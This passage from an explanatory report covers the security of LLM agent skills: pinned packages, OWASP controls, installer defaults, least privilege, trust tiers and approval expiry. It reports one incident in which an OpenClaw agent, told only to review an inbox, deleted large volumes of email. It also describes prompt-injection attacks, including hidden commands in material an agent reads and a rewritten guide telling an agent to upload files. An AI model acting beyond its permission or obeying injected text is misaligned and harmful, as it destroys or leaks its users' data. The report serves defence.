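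A saved guide has weaknesses too. It may contain links, and an agent that follows one will read live web pages again. It also misses corrections. If the publisher adds a warning that one of the commands also deletes backups, the company's copy won't include it.

### Pinned packages keep their flaws

A pinned package also misses later security fixes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for known flaws in the packages used by all 48,682 skills on ClawHub as of March 2026. They could work out exact package versions for only 3,128 skills. Of these, 1,555 (49.6%) relied on at least one version with a publicly known flaw. When they counted only exact pins and lock files, which record exact versions automatically, the share was 50.7%.

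In 78.3% of the 1,555 skills, at least one of these flaws was already public when the author published the skill. It had typically been public for almost two years, and a fixed release nearly always existed, so these cases are failures of the original review rather than drift. However, about four in ten of the individual flaws became public only after the skill was published, and a pin set on the first day keeps those in place too.

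Skill authors rarely change a package version. Six months later, 88.7% of the flaws were still there, and authors had upgraded or removed the affected package in only 1.7% of cases, even though they had released new versions of 55% of the affected skills in that time.

The danger is much smaller than these counts suggest. Li, Guo and colleagues found that input from an agent could reach the flawed part of the package in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). In sandbox tests, they exploited none of the 14 package flaws they tried, but 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code. An organisation that treats every package alert as urgent would spend most of its effort on flaws that its agents can't trigger.

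Researchers disagree about whether pinning is worth it. The same paper cites one study in which pinning alone did not protect against attacks through packages, and another in which letting versions float reduced the number of outdated and vulnerable ones. An unpinned skill gets fixes and hostile releases equally fast. As a compromise, some package managers can now ignore a new release for its first 24 to 72 hours to give others time to find malicious code. For a skill that deletes storage, pinning is probably still better, as long as somebody follows the security notices and reviews each upgrade.

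### OWASP's controls for Update Drift

OWASP recommends six controls for Update Drift, its entry on outdated or badly updated skills. Most of them act on the skill's files.

| Control | Does it reach changes in the environment? |
|---|---|
| Pin installed skills to content hashes | No |
| Verify a cryptographic signature on every update | No |
| Freeze skills in production, so that edits don't take effect while the agent is running | No |
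| Follow registries' security notices and raise an alert when an installed skill has a known flaw | Partly: news of a flaw can arrive while the files stay the same |
| Have a person approve every update | No, because a change in the environment produces no update to approve |
| Keep an inventory with each skill's version, hash and date of last verification | Only if "verification" means testing the skill in its current environment |

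These controls suit the problem they address. A company that adopted all six could identify which skill deleted the customer exports, but it might not have prevented the deletion.

### What installers and registries do by default

In April, GitHub (2026) added a skill installation command to its command-line tool. According to GitHub's manual page *gh skill install*, if the user gives no version, the command installs the latest tagged release or, if there is none, the current state of the repository's default branch. Users can pin a skill to a tag or to a commit, a snapshot of the repository with its own hash. According to *gh skill update*, the update command compares the installed folder's hash with the one in the source repository and skips pinned skills with a notice. It would therefore report no update for release-cleanup if somebody had rewritten only the online guide.

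Anthropic runs a community marketplace for plugins, which are packages that can include skills. Anthropic's *discover plugins* says each plugin there has passed automated screening and the catalogue pins it to one commit. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, which summarises Anthropic's documentation, reports that official marketplaces update automatically by default but third-party and local ones don't. Administrators can change either setting.

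Automatic updates can carry an old approval over to new content. According to a June 2026 blog post on the security of skill registries, agent programs commonly reinstall each skill on their list at the next launch without asking the user again, even if the new version requires a password or access key that the old one didn't. Some registries also let publishers rename a skill, merge it with another or transfer it to a new owner, and the next update follows the change. A company that pins a skill by name and version number, without a hash, may therefore run content it never reviewed.

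### Limiting what a run can damage

Unlike pins, permissions can limit harm from changes nobody foresaw. Let V be the value of everything a run could destroy or leak with its access. If the risk is r(t), the expected loss from a run is at most r(t) × V. Drift can raise r(t) to 1, but the loss still can't exceed V.

Suppose the agent's key can delete storage worth $2 million to the company. The engineer moves all scratch files, which would cost $500 to recreate, to a separate project and gives the agent a key that works only there. Even if every run then goes wrong, each one costs at most $500. The maximum loss can grow, however, if a colleague stores something valuable in the scratch project or an administrator expands the key's permissions.

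Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Red Hat said in a March 2026 article on skill security that an agent should never have more permissions than the user it works for, and ideally only those the current task needs. OWASP recommends separate credentials for each skill instead of one key for the whole agent. It also reports that Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to review her inbox without taking any action, and the agent deleted large volumes of email before anyone stopped it. With read-only access, it could not have deleted any email, however it interpreted her instruction.

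The table compares four limits on the original, unpinned release-cleanup. In the third column, an attacker has rewritten the guide with instructions for the agent to upload live files to an outside server.

| Limit | If customer exports appear under "tmp-" | If the guide tells the agent to upload live files | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key works only in a project where only the build program can create buckets | The agent can't reach the exports | The agent can't read the live files with this key | Somebody has to set up the project and move the scratch files |
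| The agent can contact only listed network destinations | No protection | The upload fails, unless the attacker can receive files through a listed service | A new package source fails until an administrator adds it |
| A person confirms each deletion | The exports survive if the person recognises them | No protection | Runs wait for an answer |
| Deleted buckets stay recoverable for 30 days | The company can restore the exports if somebody notices in time | No protection | Storage costs more, and data that the company promised to erase lasts longer |

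The separate project works best here because it enforces what was only a habit. Other teams can no longer put exports where the agent deletes things, whether or not they know about the skill.

Limits on network destinations matter most for skills that handle secrets. Among 264 skills with exploitable flaws in their own code, Li, Guo and colleagues found that 46% both read a secret and used the network in the same code, so a single planted command could steal a credential. OWASP recommends listing the permitted domains for each skill instead of switching network access on or off. An attacker may still get around the list by renting storage from the company's own cloud provider.

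Confirmation only helps if people read what they are approving. If release-cleanup deletes ten buckets a week and asks about each one, somebody has to answer about 520 questions a year, nearly all of them about scratch files. People soon approve these without reading them. One list per run, showing who created each bucket and who last read from it, would work better than ten separate questions that give only a bucket's name.

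The host can also limit how an agent runs commands. In one experiment, Li, Guo and colleagues hid commands in material that an agent read while using skills with suspected flaws. The agent copied the hidden text into its own command line, where the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) usually ran it before the skill had started. The attack worked on 97 of 200 skills. The researchers then repeated those 97 cases with the same skills. The hidden command ran in 92 cases with the shell, but in only 10 with a tool that starts one program and passes everything else to it as plain text. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The tool would also break skills that rely on the shell to chain commands.

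Default settings are often looser than any of this. According to OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by OWASP, tools in a user's main session run directly on the machine with full access. Users can turn on a sandbox, but OWASP says most never do. The optional list of allowed tools in a skill's header is also an unreliable limit. Red Hat recommends it for restricting an agent, but some hosts treat the listed tools as pre-approved, so the list can remove a confirmation that the user would otherwise have seen.

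### Trust earned through a good record

Supervising every run of every skill would take too much time, so a company may want to supervise proven skills less. The survey that supplied the four-part definition of a skill proposes four tiers of trust:

- Tier 1: The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
- Tier 2: The agent can read the instructions. This adds protection only if the host blocks the agent's tools in the meantime, since the text might otherwise lead it to act straight away.
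- Tier 3: The skill can act, but either a person approves each action or the skill runs in a restricted sandbox.
- Tier 4: The skill acts without approval for each action, within preset limits and under monitoring.

Untrusted skills start in Tier 1, and the host controls when a skill moves up, regardless of what is written in the skill. A skill that behaves reliably over several runs in Tier 3 can move to Tier 4, but a single safety violation should move it back down.

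One objection is that a good record is evidence only about the environment in which the skill earned it. Release-cleanup could have a hundred clean runs before the first export arrives, and they would not show whether the next run will be safe. Promotion also changes the conditions, because a person approves the skill's actions in Tier 3 but not in Tier 4. Clean runs in Tier 3 are evidence about the skill and its approver together, as with the Therac-20 and its interlocks. Demotion may also come too late, because the first violation can be a permanent deletion that may go unreported at first.

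The best reply is that the environment also changes while the skill builds its record. Over a year of weekly runs, colleagues create new buckets, maintainers publish new releases and the guide's publisher edits the page. If none of these changes led to harm, the record is evidence that the skill is safe under ordinary change, not just in one fixed environment.

This is right, but the evidence accumulates slowly. If a harmful change is equally likely in every month, and independent from month to month, the bound for clean test runs also applies to clean months. Twelve clean months then give a 95% upper bound of 22% on the monthly chance of a harmful change, and three years give 8%. The estimate also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is false if an attacker waits for the promotion before acting. A good record is therefore a reasonable basis for Tier 4 if people can undo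 the skill's mistakes, but not for letting the skill delete things permanently without a further check.

### Approvals with an end date

An expiry date limits how long an approval can outlive the assumptions behind it. Suppose those assumptions fail λ times a year on average, at random moments, and the company accepts a chance δ that they have failed unnoticed. By the formula for the gap between checking and acting, the approval should then last at most T years, where

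T = −ln(1 − δ) / λ, or about δ/λ when δ is small.

With δ at 5%, release-cleanup's approval should last about 37 days if its assumptions fail once every two years. Approval for a headline-writing skill whose assumptions fail once in 20 years could last just over a year. Nobody knows λ exactly, but even rough guesses show that using the same expiry interval for all skills makes little sense.

By the same formula, release-cleanup's approval would have to expire in less than 18 hours to keep the chance of an unnoticed failure below one in a thousand. Expiry is impractical for a limit that strict, so the company would need a check before each deletion or a key that gives no access to anything valuable.

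If the host blocks a skill on its end date, an engineer may find that the skill for restoring backups expired the night before a server failed. A gentler rule would move an expired skill to Tier 3, where a person approves each action until somebody renews the skill. Renewal has to include a real check of the environment, since a manager could otherwise renew 200 skills in an afternoon without opening any of them.

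### Owners and retirement

Someone has to be responsible for the renewal. OWASP describes the "orphaned skill", which stays active with a developer's credentials after the developer leaves the company. It recommends keeping an inventory of who installed each skill and having a procedure for withdrawing skills when people leave. Its proposed universal skill format has fields for the author and the date of the last scan, but none for an expiry date or the person responsible for the skill at the organisation using it.

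If release-cleanup had a named owner, the other team could ask that person before using the "tmp-" prefix, but only if it knew the skill existed. The company could help by showing the owner's name and the deletion rule on the page where people create buckets.

An owner can also decide that a skill is no longer worth keeping. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that automates part of this work for whole libraries. The program records each skill's preconditions, operation, output, validator (a check on the output) and known failures. It then scores the skill on how often recent tasks used it successfully, how many near-duplicates it has, whether its output fits the skills that depend on it, how often it fails, and whether it lacks a validator. It uses these scores to merge, repair or retire skills and to add missing validators. The program mostly follows fixed rules, so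 it makes almost no calls to a language model.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the full system completed 79.5% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best competing method. Without the step that retires skills, success fell to 73.2%. But the full system includes its own planner, and in a separate comparison, an ordinary planner given the same details about each task also completed 79.5%. The benefit of tidying the library was small in a test that isolated it better. When seven existing agents used the library before and after tidying, their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points.

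Song and colleagues measured task success, not safety, and their rules would keep the most worrying skills. The program retires a skill only if it is rarely useful and has a duplicate. It would keep release-cleanup, which runs every week and reports success. It would also keep a skill that deletes old customer accounts once a year, if that skill had no duplicate. The account-deletion skill is a good candidate for retirement on safety grounds, because its assumptions have a year to become false between runs and an employee could do the job by hand in an afternoon.

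To retire a skill, its owner has to delete its folder, cancel its access key and remove it from any program that calls it by name. If the owner deletes only the folder, a program may still request the skill's task, such as a cleanup, and an agent that can still use the old key may improvise a way to do it.
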